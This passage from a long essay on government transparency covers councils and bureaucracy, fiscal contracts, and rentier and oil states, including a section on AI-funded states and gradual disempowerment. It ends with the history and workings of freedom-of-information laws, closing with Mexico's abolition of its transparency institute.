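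The cross-cultural data offer some support for the idea that officials can replace councils. About a third of the societies had bureaucrats, meaning officials whom the ruler chose from outside the ruler's family. In societies without bureaucrats, land was considerably more variable where there was a council, but in societies with bureaucrats it was about equally variable with or without one. This is what we would expect if rulers with officials no longer needed a council for information. It does not show that bureaucrats caused any council to disappear, and the lack of a relationship among societies with bureaucrats may only reflect how few of them were in the sample.

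### How far the evidence goes

All of this evidence is correlational. In *Historical Government*, a review of research on early states, Heldring (2025) notes that empirical studies have typically relied on geographical differences, and calls for more tests of the mechanisms behind state formation. The cross-cultural sample shows that councils were more common on patchy land, but not that any ruler set one up to learn about harvests. Heldring also found that early states varied widely in how they were organized, so we should be wary of explaining them by a single cause.

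A council could also be very narrow. In *Origins of early democracy*, a conference paper that retests the theory on a new dataset, Carugati objects that "democracy" in these studies "simply means the presence of a council". Stasavage deliberately includes oligarchies, partly because the few people on a central council often had to face a wider council at home. Only chiefs attended the Huron's central council, for instance, but each also had a village council. Still, a ruler who needs information has to consult only the people who have it. If a dozen landowners know what the district produces, the theory gives the ruler no reason to consult their tenants.

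*The distribution of power and inclusiveness across deep time* (Feinman, Stasavage and colleagues, 2026) scored 40 cases from 31 past polities on how autocratic they were, using evidence such as palaces, public squares and inscriptions. Population size explained only about 11 percent of the variation, which suggests that being small matters less than Stasavage's book implies. Autocracy was more common where rulers had income from sources such as mines or royal estates and depended less on taxing their people. The study also complicates the claim about bureaucracy. Polities whose officials owed their posts to kinship or loyalty to the ruler tended to be autocratic, while those that chose officials on merit tended to share power. In the 31 cases with data, this difference accounted for about half the variation in autocracy.

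Feinman and colleagues suggest that governments that share power need competent officials because they rely on collecting taxes from a broad population. That may be true, but their measure of meritocracy depends partly on whether officials served at the ruler's whim, so some of the correlation between shared power and meritocracy comes from the measure itself. China also fits this explanation poorly, since its emperors used examinations to recruit officials without depending on networks they didn't control. A bureaucracy seems to replace consent when its officials answer only to the ruler, however well qualified they are.

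### Why modern democracies have both

The most obvious objection to the theory is that many of the states that see their people best today are democracies. Danes can hide almost none of their wages from the tax authority, yet they elect the parliament that sets the taxes. *Review of The Decline and Rise of Democracy* (Visnjic, 2020) describes modern democracy as having absorbed some autocratic features, including a centralized bureaucracy.

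Stasavage argues that it matters whether bureaucracy or councils come first. A ruler who already has a bureaucracy has little reason to create a council. But if councils come first, people get used to acting together, and they can go on constraining the ruler after a bureaucracy arrives. They may even help build and manage it. For centuries, European rulers were too weak to do without assemblies. By the time they had strong bureaucracies, the assemblies were well established and could govern large countries.

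This explanation holds only if political habits outlast the conditions that produced them. There is some evidence that they do. Across 73 countries, those where past societies had councils score about one point higher today on a seven-point scale of limits on executive power. But Ahmed and Stasavage say their own theory implies no such persistence, since technology that makes production easier to observe should weaken the case for councils. They also note that the territories of past societies match modern borders poorly. Stasavage claims only that democracy is less likely when bureaucracy comes first, which makes the claim hard to refute and leaves room for exceptions such as South Korea, where kings recruited officials by examination for centuries before the first free election.

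Rulers may have another reason to hold elections even when they can see what everyone earns. Laurent-Luchetti, Rohner and Thoenig argue in *Informational Dividend of Democracy* that civil conflict breaks out when one group underestimates the strength of another. Free elections reveal how many people each side can mobilize, so an autocrat may rationally accept them despite the risk of losing power. A tax register can't provide this information, though modern surveillance might.

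## Why rulers who need taxes open their books

Even a ruler who knows what everyone owns may struggle to collect a share of it. A merchant can ship goods abroad, a farmer can hide a cow, and a lender can keep the money at home. If the ruler needs revenue badly enough, offering these people something in return may cost less than chasing them. A fiscal contract is an explicit or implied exchange in which taxpayers comply and rulers give them services, a voice or information.

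In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), the standard account, Margaret Levi assumes that rulers want as much revenue as they can get but are limited by their subjects' bargaining power and the cost of collection. Forcing everyone to pay is expensive, so rulers rely on what Levi calls quasi-voluntary compliance, in which people choose to pay, knowing that the state may punish them if they don't. They pay more readily if they believe that the ruler will keep the bargain and that other people are paying too. Both beliefs are hard to hold without some information about what the government collects and spends.

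In *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, Bates and Lien (1985) modelled governments that bargain with the people whose assets they want to tax. They concluded that these people may get a better deal the more easily they can move their assets. A merchant, for example, can ship cloth away from a bad policy, but a farmer can't move a field. The rise of parliaments in western Europe inspired the model, but its prediction isn't especially democratic, since a government will listen to whoever can most easily take their wealth elsewhere, and that may be a small group.

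### The English Parliament and the king's accounts

The Stuart kings, who ruled England for most of the seventeenth century, were nearly always short of money. People expected a king to "live on his own", paying for government out of crown lands and customs duties. Parliament's influence came mainly from its power to vote extra taxes, usually for a war. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) describes how the kings tried to manage without Parliament. They sold crown lands, which left them with less income the next year. They also sold monopolies and titles, and forced rich subjects to lend them money. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 for one year, then refused to repay it, and the lenders did not get their money back until 1628.

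Parliament offered taxes in exchange for limits on royal power, and the kings often dissolved it rather than agree. In the 1630s, new customs duties brought in so much that Charles I had little reason to bargain and could almost govern without calling Parliament.

After the revolution of 1688 replaced James II with William III and Mary II, Parliament secured sole authority over new taxes, a veto over spending and a right to audit. In the winter of 1690–91 it passed *An Act for Appointing and Enabling Commissioners to Examine Take and State* the public accounts. The reasoning in the preamble is close to Levi's. Parliament wanted to know whether officials had spent the money on its intended purposes, so that subjects would be "incouraged more chearfully to undergoe the like Burthens".

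The act named nine commissioners and paid them £500 each. They could summon anyone, demand any books or papers, and question people under oath, and they had to report to the monarchs and to both houses of Parliament. They also had to find out what had happened to the money that James II's government had received for warship repairs that nobody had carried out. They could ask which members of Parliament were taking payments from the revenue, but not about the monarchs' private spending or money for the secret service. Their powers lasted only a year.

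North and Weingast exaggerate when they describe the right to audit as one that Parliament had never held before. A Victorian article on Dickens Journals Online recounts that in 1667 the Commons decided that money voted for a war with the Dutch should go only to that war. Commissioners then examined the accounts and questioned Samuel Pepys, the diarist, about the navy's spending. Change after 1688 was slow. William Shaw, the editor of the Treasury's records, explains in *Introduction, Part 3* (1931) that Parliament had promised Charles II £1.2 million a year and let him spend it as he pleased, without any report. William III still controlled his ministers closely, and Shaw thought the Commons appointed commissioners because it had no other means of control. Parliament took about another century to take over the executive.

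The government's credit improved much faster. According to North and Weingast, its debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, or roughly 40 percent of national income. The rate on long-term loans fell from 14 percent in the early 1690s to between 6 and 8 percent by the end of the decade, and to 3 percent in the 1730s, although a borrower who suddenly wants that much more money would normally have to pay a higher rate. Lenders had apparently come to believe that the government would repay them.

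It's hard to tell how much the audits contributed, because other changes happened in the same years and one country's history isn't enough to separate their effects. Parliament set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on each loan, and judges gained protection from dismissal by the king. The new Bank of England handled the government's loans, which would have made it difficult for the government to draw on a new loan while defaulting on an old one. The veto probably mattered more than the audits, since lenders gain little from learning that a king is wasting their money if nobody can stop him. But the audits gave Parliament the information it needed to use the veto well.

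### Necker's surplus

Jacques Necker, a Genevan banker who ran the finances of Louis XVI of France, hoped to get some of the same benefit from publicity alone. France had always kept its finances secret, while England submitted its accounts to Parliament every year and then printed them. In *Account to the King* (1781), Necker argued that this was one reason for England's enormous credit, because lenders who could compare income with spending had no need to imagine the worst. He also thought that ministers would behave better from the start if they knew they would have to publish their accounts.

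The report caused a sensation. Modern editors put the number of copies at 100,000, though the foreign minister, the Count of Vergennes, mentioned only 20,000 when he attacked it that year. In *Memorandum against Necker*, Vergennes complained that thousands of French readers had now learned that experienced people did not believe the king's statements about money. He thought publishing accounts might suit the English, whom he considered selfish and calculating, but that it insulted the French, who trusted their kings. Necker left office in May 1781.

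The accounts showed a surplus of 10.2 million livres, but they covered only the "ordinary" budget and left out the cost of the American war, which Necker was paying for with loans. In *Royal Accounting as Political Discourse*, Soll calls their accuracy questionable and doubts Necker's boast that no French finance minister had ever published such figures before. According to World History Encyclopedia's *Assembly of Notables of 1787*, Charles Alexandre de Calonne, who became finance minister in 1783, later claimed that Necker had hidden a deficit of 40 million livres.

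Calonne had reasons to discredit Necker, a popular rival. Eugene White's *Was There a Solution to the Ancien Régime's Financial Dilemma?* (1989) points out that even Calonne attacked only errors in the ordinary budget. Leaving out war spending was normal at the time, and critics objected to it only later. White also argues that lasting peacetime deficits did not appear until the mid-1780s, after Necker's successors had abandoned earlier reforms. The ordinary budget may therefore have been in better shape in 1781 than Calonne claimed, but readers who thought the surplus accounted for all spending, including the war, were badly misled.

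This made things awkward for later ministers, since a government with a surplus has no obvious need for new taxes. By 1786 the deficit was a sixth of the royal budget. The king summoned an Assembly of Notables, and in *Programs of Reform*, his address to its opening session in February 1787, Calonne asked it to support a uniform tax across the kingdom. As the crown approached the limit of what it could borrow, its long-term debt yielded more than 9 percent, while British government bonds yielded an average of 4.64 percent in the 1780s.

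The English commissioners examined accounts written by other people, whom they could put under oath. Necker wrote his own report, and no French body had comparable powers to check it. A ruler who needs money has a reason to publish accounts, but also a reason to make them look good. Necker's report supports the idea that borrowing encourages openness, but suggests that lenders and taxpayers get reliable figures only if someone else can inspect the books.

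### States that can do without taxpayers

If rulers open their books because they need taxpayers, rulers with another source of income should keep their books closed. The economist Hossein Mahdavy used Iran as the main example in a 1970 essay on rentier states, which regularly receive large payments from abroad, usually for oil. In *The Rentier State* (1987), Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani extended the idea to politics. A government funded by oil hands out money instead of collecting it, so its citizens have less to bargain with and perhaps less reason to complain.

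In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross tested whether oil wealth makes states less democratic, using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. States that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, and the pattern was not confined to the Middle East. Ross found tentative support for three explanations. Oil-rich governments can keep people quiet with low taxes and generous spending, they can afford larger security forces, and their economies can grow without the changes in education and work that tend to make people demand a say in government.

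Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that such comparisons can mislead, because a badly governed country may depend on oil only because its government has ruined the rest of the economy. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they instead followed each country over time, in some cases from the nineteenth century. Countries generally didn't become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. If anything, greater reliance went with more democracy.

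Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that this long view combines two very different periods. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalized the industry and took the money themselves. When Andersen and Ross accounted for this change in the same data, they found that oil did hinder democracy from about 1980 onwards. This fits the theory well, because the theory is about the government's income rather than the amount of oil in the ground. But the evidence then comes from only a few recent decades, and mostly from autocracies that stayed autocratic rather than democracies that collapsed.

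All these studies measure democracy, which is only loosely related to whether people can find out what their government is doing. *Why Resource-poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (Egorov, Guriev and Sonin, 2009) addresses openness more directly. A dictator can't easily tell which officials are lazy or corrupt, and a free press will expose some of them. But it will also show citizens how bad the dictator is. A dictator who needs a productive economy may accept this risk to get better officials, whereas one with plenty of oil can tolerate bad officials and censor the press. Egorov and colleagues compared each country with itself over time and found that more oil went with less media freedom, especially in countries that were not democracies. Their measure of media freedom relies on expert ratings, which can be subjective, but the result is roughly what we would expect from the fiscal contract.

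### Whether taxes make people pay attention

These studies leave open whether taxes themselves lead people to demand more from a government. Laura Paler tested this in Blora, a poor district on the Indonesian island of Java, for *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013). In a public information campaign with 1,863 people, Paler randomly assigned some to learn about the taxes that people like them paid to the government, and others to learn about the money the government received from other sources. Paler also randomly varied who got detailed information about how the district spent its budget.

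People who had been thinking about taxes were more willing to monitor the government and act against the incumbent than people who had been thinking about outside money, when neither group had the spending information. Among people who did have it, both groups cared equally about misuse. So a government's source of income affects how closely people watch it, but telling them how it spends the money may make up for the difference. However, governments that live on outside money have the least reason to tell them.

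In *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020), Jonathan Weigel studied a property tax in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The provincial government sent tax collectors to a random selection of the city's 356 neighbourhoods. For most residents, it was the first time the state had registered them or asked them to pay a formal tax. The share who paid was 11.6 percent in these neighbourhoods and 0.1 percent elsewhere.

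Weigel then measured whether residents attended town hall meetings or submitted evaluations of the government. Participation was about 5 percentage points (31 percent) higher where the collectors had been, even though taking part cost people roughly a day's household income. Some of the people the state had made more legible to itself responded by trying to hold it accountable. But both experiments measured only what citizens did, so they don't show that officials became more open.

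### If AI pays the taxes

Some researchers fear that AI could turn most states into something like rentier states. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments serve people partly because they can't function without citizens who work, pay taxes, fight and run government offices. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this everyday dependence matters more than elections do, and that we overlook it because no government has ever been without it.

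AI could weaken several forms of dependence at once:

- **Taxes.** If AI does most of the work, most revenue will come from AI profits, and a government will gain less from having educated and productive citizens.
- **Security.** Police and soldiers can refuse orders, and a government that hurts their families risks a coup. Autonomous weapons can't be relied on to refuse, and better surveillance could let a government stop protests before they grow.
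- **Administration.** Human officials use their own judgement when they apply the law, and others can question them about it. A government that replaces them with AI loses this check, and people may find its decisions harder to understand.

Kulveit and colleagues add that rulers may like AI administrators because, if rulers can control them, they won't take bribes or build up power of their own. In Egorov and colleagues' model, a dictator tolerates a free press because it exposes bad officials. That implies a dictator with obedient AI officials would have less need for the press, even in a country with no oil.

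*The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025), makes a similar argument about investment. States and companies look after people because people earn them money or can threaten their power. A state that taxes workers gains from building schools, roads and reliable courts, but a state that taxes AI can put the money into data centres instead. Drago and Laine expect the effect to be stronger than with oil, because oil wells still need some workers and an oil state that expects its wells to run dry has a reason to develop the rest of its economy.

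Drago and Laine also suggest checking for this curse by measuring the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on AI companies. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022. Oil provides about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. If the share from AI companies reaches levels like these, Drago and Laine would conclude that the curse is taking hold.

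The economics of taxation supports part of this story. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, show that the most a government can raise from taxing work approaches zero as labour's share of income does. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, give the formula in terms of capital's share. In terms of labour's share of income, *s*, it becomes:

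largest possible labour tax revenue as a share of GDP = *s* / (1 + *εs*)

Here *ε* measures how strongly the taxable labour base shrinks when the tax rises. Suppose *ε* is 0.5. If workers receive 60 percent of income, roughly the share in the United States, a labour tax could raise at most 46 percent of GDP. If workers receive 10 percent, the tax could raise at most 9.5 percent, which wouldn't pay for a modern welfare state. Real governments stay well below these theoretical ceilings.

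Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing consumption while people still do most of the consuming, because taxing AI companies' capital straight away would discourage investment. A government could therefore lose most of its revenue from wages without relying much more on corporate taxes, and the test that Drago and Laine propose could miss the change.

People would still pay consumption taxes, but whether this gave them any leverage would depend on where they got their money. People living on dividends could withhold revenue by spending less or moving abroad, but those living on government payments would have none to withhold, because their taxes would only return part of what the government had given them.

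Korinek and Lockwood also consider a later stage, in which AI systems own the capital and spend much of what they produce on purposes that don't benefit people. The government then has to tax AI capital directly. If it takes too much, the capital grows slowly and people have less in the future, and if it takes too little, they have less now. In a simple version of the model, the best annual rate is

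*τ* = 1 − *β*

where *β* is how much people value consumption next year relative to consumption this year. At *β* = 0.96, the government takes 4 percent a year, and people live entirely on the proceeds. The model assumes a government that wants to make people as well off as possible. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a government would go on wanting this once it no longer needed them, so a well-designed tax does not answer their argument.

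### How far the comparison with oil holds

Norway is the obvious counterexample. It has invested its oil income in a fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and its people are among the richest and happiest in the world. Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* quotes the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who points out that when Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption and a press that examined how the system worked. It also cites Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already relatively democratic did not.

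This resembles Stasavage's argument that councils can survive the arrival of a bureaucracy if the councils come first. Today's rich democracies are much more like Norway before its oil than like a typical rentier state, so the evidence on oil gives little reason to expect them to collapse when their tax base shifts. But Norway still gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil, and Norwegians still staff its army and ministries, so we haven't seen whether its democracy would survive if the state stopped depending on its citizens in all of these ways at once.

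Voters also have power that doesn't depend on what they produce. Retired people mostly don't work, yet politicians in democracies court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections may continue, but worry that elections will matter less if politicians rely on AI to work out which laws to pass and what existing ones mean. That could happen, though it would take more than a change in tax revenue. Voters who saw it coming could also vote to prevent it while they still had other kinds of leverage.

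Oil income does not always leave people poor, either. Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Figures from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, quoted in *The Intelligence Curse*, show that this is plainly wrong about Oman. Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both autocracies that received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea were still at 109 per 1,000.

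Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil wealth when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and cheap drones could make revolts much less frightening. Even where the threat of revolt works, it gets people welfare rather than accountability, since a ruler can build clinics without showing anyone the budget.

Taxing AI could prevent a fiscal crisis, but it might do nothing for people's bargaining power. Irwin and colleagues propose a percentage tax on what companies charge customers for tokens, the small units of text that AI models process and that companies already use for billing. Each country would tax the AI used there, so even countries without AI companies would get revenue. Cloud providers would help check the companies' reported sales.

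They recommend passing such a tax soon, before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. But if being able to fund themselves from AI revenue leads governments to neglect people, a tax that supplies this revenue could make the problem worse. Consumers would bear some of the cost, since the tax would apply only to final use, but they might not notice it in the price. The results from Blora suggest that consumers who didn't notice the tax would watch the government less closely, unless someone showed them how it spent the money.

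Giving people assets might preserve more of their leverage. Korinek and Lockwood discuss a national fund that invests in AI, and "Universal Basic Capital", which would spread ownership of AI companies widely. If the government controls the fund, people depend on the government for payments. If people own shares themselves, the government must ask them for part of their income, and Bates and Lien's argument implies that they would get a better bargain if they could also move the shares abroad.

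AI also differs from oil as a source of revenue. Oil stays in the ground, and since the 1970s governments have usually owned it. AI companies are more like the merchant with a cargo of cloth, because they can move what a government would tax. Irwin and colleagues note that multinational technology companies already avoid tax by assigning their intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries. A government that depended on AI companies for revenue would still have to bargain, but with a few firms instead of millions of workers. It would have good reason to be open with those firms, but it could do so in private meetings without publishing anything.

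## How governments became readable, from published law to freedom of information

Some governments opened their accounts because they needed taxes and loans, but most of what people can now read about their governments became public for other reasons. Over more than 2,500 years, people gained access to the law, debates in parliament, official documents, the reasons for decisions and finally almost any record they ask for. Usually a group harmed by secrecy had to force these changes.

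### Written law

The oldest surviving Greek law on stone, from Dreros in Crete, dates from the seventh century BCE. It barred anyone who had held the city's top office from holding it again for ten years. Few people in Dreros could read, but because the law was carved on a temple wall, an ambitious official could not easily misstate it.

In early Rome, aristocratic magistrates and priests knew the law and applied it to everyone else. According to the historian Livy, in 462 BCE a tribune of the plebeians (the ordinary citizens) proposed that a commission write laws to limit the consuls' power. The aristocrats obstructed the proposal for about a decade before Rome posted the laws, known as the Twelve Tables, around 450 BCE. Livy wrote four centuries later, so some of this may be legend.

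The Twelve Tables set out Romans' rights but not how to enforce them. Priests still controlled the exact words a litigant had to use and the calendar of days when people could go to court. The jurist Gaius describes a man who sued over his cut vines and lost because he said "vines" instead of "trees", the word used in the tables. In 304 BCE Gnaeus Flavius, a clerk whose father had been a slave, published the calendar and the required wording.

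### Debates and documents

In the eighteenth century, Britain's House of Commons treated reporting its debates as an offence. Secrecy had once protected members from a king who might punish them for what they said, but by the 1730s it mainly protected them from voters. Magazines got around the ban by presenting the debates as those of the "Senate of Lilliput". Samuel Johnson wrote many of these reports from scraps of information and made up much of the wording.

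In 1771 the House of Commons tried to arrest several newspaper printers for reporting its debates. Magistrates in the City of London, including the radical John Wilkes, released them and charged a Commons messenger with assault for seizing one of them. The Commons sent the Lord Mayor and another magistrate to the Tower of London, but crowds supported the prisoners, and the House stopped enforcing its ban on reporting, though it didn't formally give it up until 1971. The printers could hardly have won without the City, which had its own courts and was willing to use them.

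Sweden had gone further five years earlier. Its Freedom of the Press Act of 1766 abolished most censorship and let anyone copy and print most official documents. Anders Chydenius, a clergyman from what is now Finland, was its best-known advocate. His party, the Caps, had recently taken power from the Hats, who had governed in secrecy for decades. The Caps wanted the public to see what the Hats had done.

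The right didn't last. King Gustav III seized power in 1772 and restricted the press two years later. After another coup removed his son in 1809, Sweden restored public access to documents in a new press act in 1810. Sweden was still the only country with such a law in 1945.

### Reasons for decisions

A document can record a decision without explaining it. In the United States, companies and their lawyers complained about the powers of the agencies that Congress had created in the 1930s. In the *Chenery* case of 1943, the Supreme Court held that judges should uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave at the time, so an agency needed a good reason before it acted and couldn't rely on one its lawyers thought of later. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 made agencies state the basis and purpose of new rules, and give brief grounds when they refused an application.

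British officials had no such general duty. In 1954 an inquiry criticized officials' high-handed treatment of a landowner who wanted to recover Crichel Down, farmland that the state had taken for bombing practice. The minister resigned, and a wider review of administrative justice led to a 1958 act that required many tribunals to give reasons on request.

### Records on request

Under the 1946 act, agencies could keep records secret "for good cause found", and otherwise had to show them only to people with a direct interest. John Moss, a congressman from California, spent more than a decade investigating government secrecy with the support of newspaper editors. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which President Lyndon Johnson signed in 1966, let anyone request a record without saying why and put the burden on agencies to justify refusals in court.

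Agencies responded to the Freedom of Information Act with delays and high fees. In 1973 the Supreme Court ruled that judges could not check whether a document stamped "secret" deserved that classification. After the Watergate scandal, Congress passed amendments that set deadlines, limited fees and let judges inspect classified documents in private. President Gerald Ford vetoed the amendments in 1974, and Congress overrode the veto.

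Other countries followed slowly at first, then quickly. GIJN's *World Hits 100 Freedom of Info Laws, but Challenges Abound* (2014), from a network of investigative journalists, counts 15 laws in 1994 and 100 in 2014, when Paraguay passed its own. IISD (2019) reports a UNESCO count of 125 countries with such laws or similar provisions. The latest figure, from the United Nations (2025), is 139.

Many of the new laws came after the fall of an authoritarian government. In India, the pressure came partly from labourers in Rajasthan who suspected officials of stealing their wages. In the 1990s they held public hearings where they read out payroll records, which listed payments to people who had never done the work. Their campaign helped produce a national law in 2005. Politicians have often regretted such laws. Tony Blair, whose government passed Britain's law in 2000, later called himself a "nincompoop"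 for doing so.

The number of countries with freedom of information laws is a poor measure of how well those laws work. The UNCAC Coalition's *Celebrating International Universal Access to Information Day 2025* (2025) cites a study that found European laws of the last decade tend to be stronger than older ones. The Coalition also notes that only 17 countries have ratified the Tromsø Convention, the first treaty to recognize a general right of access to official documents.

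### What happens to a request

The United States is a useful example of how freedom of information requests work, because its agencies must report how they handle them. A requester must describe the records well enough for staff to find them. The agency then has 20 working days to respond, or up to 30 in unusual circumstances. It can withhold or black out information covered by nine exemptions, including those for national security, trade secrets, internal deliberations, privacy and police methods. An unhappy requester can appeal to the agency and eventually sue. OGIS, the federal ombudsman for these requests, also offers mediation. It handled 6,061 cases in the fiscal year ending September 2025 (OGIS, 2026).

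The U.S. Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026) gives the outcomes of the 1.64 million requests that agencies closed in the same year:

| Outcome | Share of closed requests |
|---|---|
| Agency released the records in full | 9.5% |
| Agency released part of them | 37.7% |
| Agency withheld everything under an exemption | 3.2% |
| Agency found no records | 29.7% |
| Other (improper, duplicate, withdrawn and so on) | 19.8% |

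The department says that agencies released at least some records in almost 94 percent of the requests on which they made a decision about disclosure. Among all closed requests, the figure is 47 percent. Even the lower figure may overstate how much agencies disclose, since a page that is almost entirely blacked out counts as a partial release. The figures also don't show how often agencies found no records because none existed and how often they searched badly.

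Privacy accounted for 61 percent of the exemptions agencies cited, while the exemption for classified national security information accounted for only 0.2 percent. This is partly because about 60 percent of requests went to the Department of Homeland Security, largely from immigrants and their lawyers who wanted the immigrants' own files.

Requests mostly stall in the queue. Agencies took an average of 49 days over "simple" requests, up from 23 days ten years earlier. The backlog of overdue requests rose by 27 percent in a year to 339,671, and the backlog of appeals more than doubled. Agencies received about 14 percent more requests but had 14 percent fewer staff to handle them, and OGIS's *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) notes that many experienced people had left. The remaining staff closed 9 percent more requests than the year before, so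 the system seems to be overwhelmed but still working. However, a late answer may be as useless as a refusal to someone who needs a record before a court hearing or an election.

Agencies can also shrink a backlog without releasing anything. According to MuckRock (2026), which helps people file requests, agencies have sent more letters asking whether requesters are "still interested", and often close the case days later if nobody replies. Federal News Network's *Veterans Affairs sets new record for disability and pension claims processing* (2025), a news roundup, reports that in 2025 the Energy Department wanted to discard requests from before October 2024 unless requesters emailed to confirm their interest. Some requesters surely had lost interest, likely in part because the department had taken so long.

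The Education Department counted 3,916 requests as processed, but 1,508 of them (39 percent) had been withdrawn, as Blutstein (2026) reports in *A tale of two agencies*. Across the government, the share was less than 2 percent. Even with so many withdrawals, the department's backlog grew by more than 80 percent. The figures don't show why people withdrew their requests, but they mean that the number of requests "processed" can be a poor guide to how much the public learned.

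### Who asks, and what they get

Companies are often the main users of freedom of information laws, though supporters of these laws usually have journalists and ordinary citizens in mind. In *FOIA, Inc.* (2016), law professor Margaret Kwoka examined request logs and found that commercial requesters filed most of the requests at several American agencies, including about three quarters at the Food and Drug Administration. Some wanted to learn about competitors, and others resold the records. Journalists filed a small share.

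Answering many companies' separate requests for the same inspection reports can be a poor use of public money, because it would be cheaper to publish the reports. In the 2025 fiscal year, American agencies spent about $661 million on the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) and collected $2.5 million in fees. But counting requests understates what journalists contribute, because thousands of people may read an article based on one request.

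Poor people can also use these laws to get benefits they are entitled to. *Is transparency an effective anti‐corruption strategy?* (Peisakhin and Pinto, 2010) describes an experiment in which slum dwellers in New Delhi applied for ration cards, which entitle poor families to subsidized food. Officials often delay the cards until applicants pay a bribe. The researchers randomly assigned applicants to four groups. One group only applied, another added a letter of support from a local organization, another paid a bribe, and the last followed up with a request under the information law, asking about the progress of their application. The request was almost as effective as the bribe, and both worked far better than the other two approaches.

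The request probably worked because it put a particular official at risk. Indian law gives officials 30 days to reply and allows personal fines for those who ignore the deadline, and an official who replied honestly would have to admit that somebody was holding up the application. The sample was small, at fewer than a hundred applicants, and officials might learn to ignore such requests if everybody made them. Peisakhin's follow-up study, *Transparency and Corruption* (2012), compared slum dwellers with middle-class applicants. He found that the poor got almost the same treatment as the middle class when they filed an information request, but not when they paid a bribe.

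Publishing records alone may have much less effect. India also runs a huge public employment scheme that posts every job online. Jeong, Shenoy and Zimmermann (2018), in *De Jure versus De Facto Transparency*, linked millions of these records to local elections. In the year after a close election, the winners received three times as many days of paid work as the losers. Luck largely decides close elections, so the winners' new office is the most likely explanation. The records were on a public website, but no official had to answer questions about them by a deadline.

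### Mexico abolishes its institute

Mexico had one of the strongest information laws in the world. A coalition of journalists, activists and academics campaigned for it after the country's first change of ruling party in 71 years, and it passed in 2002. The National Institute for Transparency (INAI), which enforced the law, could order any branch or level of government to release records, and agencies had almost no way to appeal. Requesters won about three out of four appeals, according to *Lessons From the Dissolution of Mexico's Information Commission* (Michener, Nieto Morales and colleagues, 2025). The institute's rulings helped journalists uncover the embezzlement of more than $580 million at the government's food agency. The Global Investigative Journalism Network credits the institute with a key role in the release of the case file on the students from the Ayotzinapa teachers' college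 who disappeared in 2014. The file contradicted the official account of their disappearance.

President Andrés Manuel López Obrador argued that the institute was unnecessary. According to Mexico News Daily's *Transparency watchdog unnecessary if government acts with rectitude*, he said the government guaranteed the right to information because it was in "permanent communication" with citizens. But a government that chooses what to communicate can leave out whatever embarrasses it. His government cut the institute's budget and refused to appoint commissioners, leaving it with too few members to issue rulings. In early 2023 he classified all data on his large infrastructure projects as a matter of national security.

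The constitutional reform that abolished INAI appeared in the official gazette in December 2024, and a new law replaced the old one the following March, according to *El nuevo modelo de acceso a la información pública en México* ("The new model of access to public information in Mexico"; Salvatierra, 2026). Transparency for the People, an agency within a government ministry, now hears appeals against the federal executive. Congress and the courts have their own appeals bodies, so each branch decides whether its own refusals to release information were justified.

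ARTICLE 19's *El rediseño y la judicialización del derecho de acceso a la información* (2026) compares the eight months before April 2025 with the eight months after. ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression, is challenging the new law in court, and it found errors in the official data. These are the best figures available, though:

- The number of requests fell by 23 percent, from 582,415 to 451,082.
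- The share that authorities dismissed without an answer rose from 1.3 to 3.6 percent.
- The share they refused because the information was classified barely changed, from 0.35 to 0.39 percent, although the new law had increased the grounds for classifying it from 13 to 17.

Formal refusals have changed little, and the larger change seems to be in the appeals. Sustaita (2026), in *Tribunal obliga a LitioMx a transparentar información que clasificó como reservada* (roughly, "Court forces LitioMx to disclose information it had classified"), cites a journalists' group's finding that requesters now win 2.4 percent of appeals. The group may count wins differently from the older figure of three in four, but that is unlikely to explain most of such a large drop. Vanguardia's *Sin INAI, el Congreso batea a los ciudadanos* (2026) (roughly, "Without INAI, Congress brushes citizens off") reports that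 the two chambers of Congress have ruled on 125 appeals and overturned none of their own refusals. The withheld information includes advisers' contracts and audits of the parliamentary parties, according to El Universal's *Sin Inai, el Congreso batea a ciudadanos en transparencia* (2026).

The courts still offer a way around this. LitioMx, the state lithium company, wanted to keep its exploration records secret until 2031 on national security grounds. After a news site litigated for four months, the company released 401 pages, which showed that it had invested nothing directly in exploring for or producing lithium in 2025. Most people can't afford four months of litigation. Periódico Zócalo's *Reporta Artículo 19 que Corte revisará Ley de Transparencia* (2026) reports that Mexico's Supreme Court will review ARTICLE 19's challenge to the transparency law.

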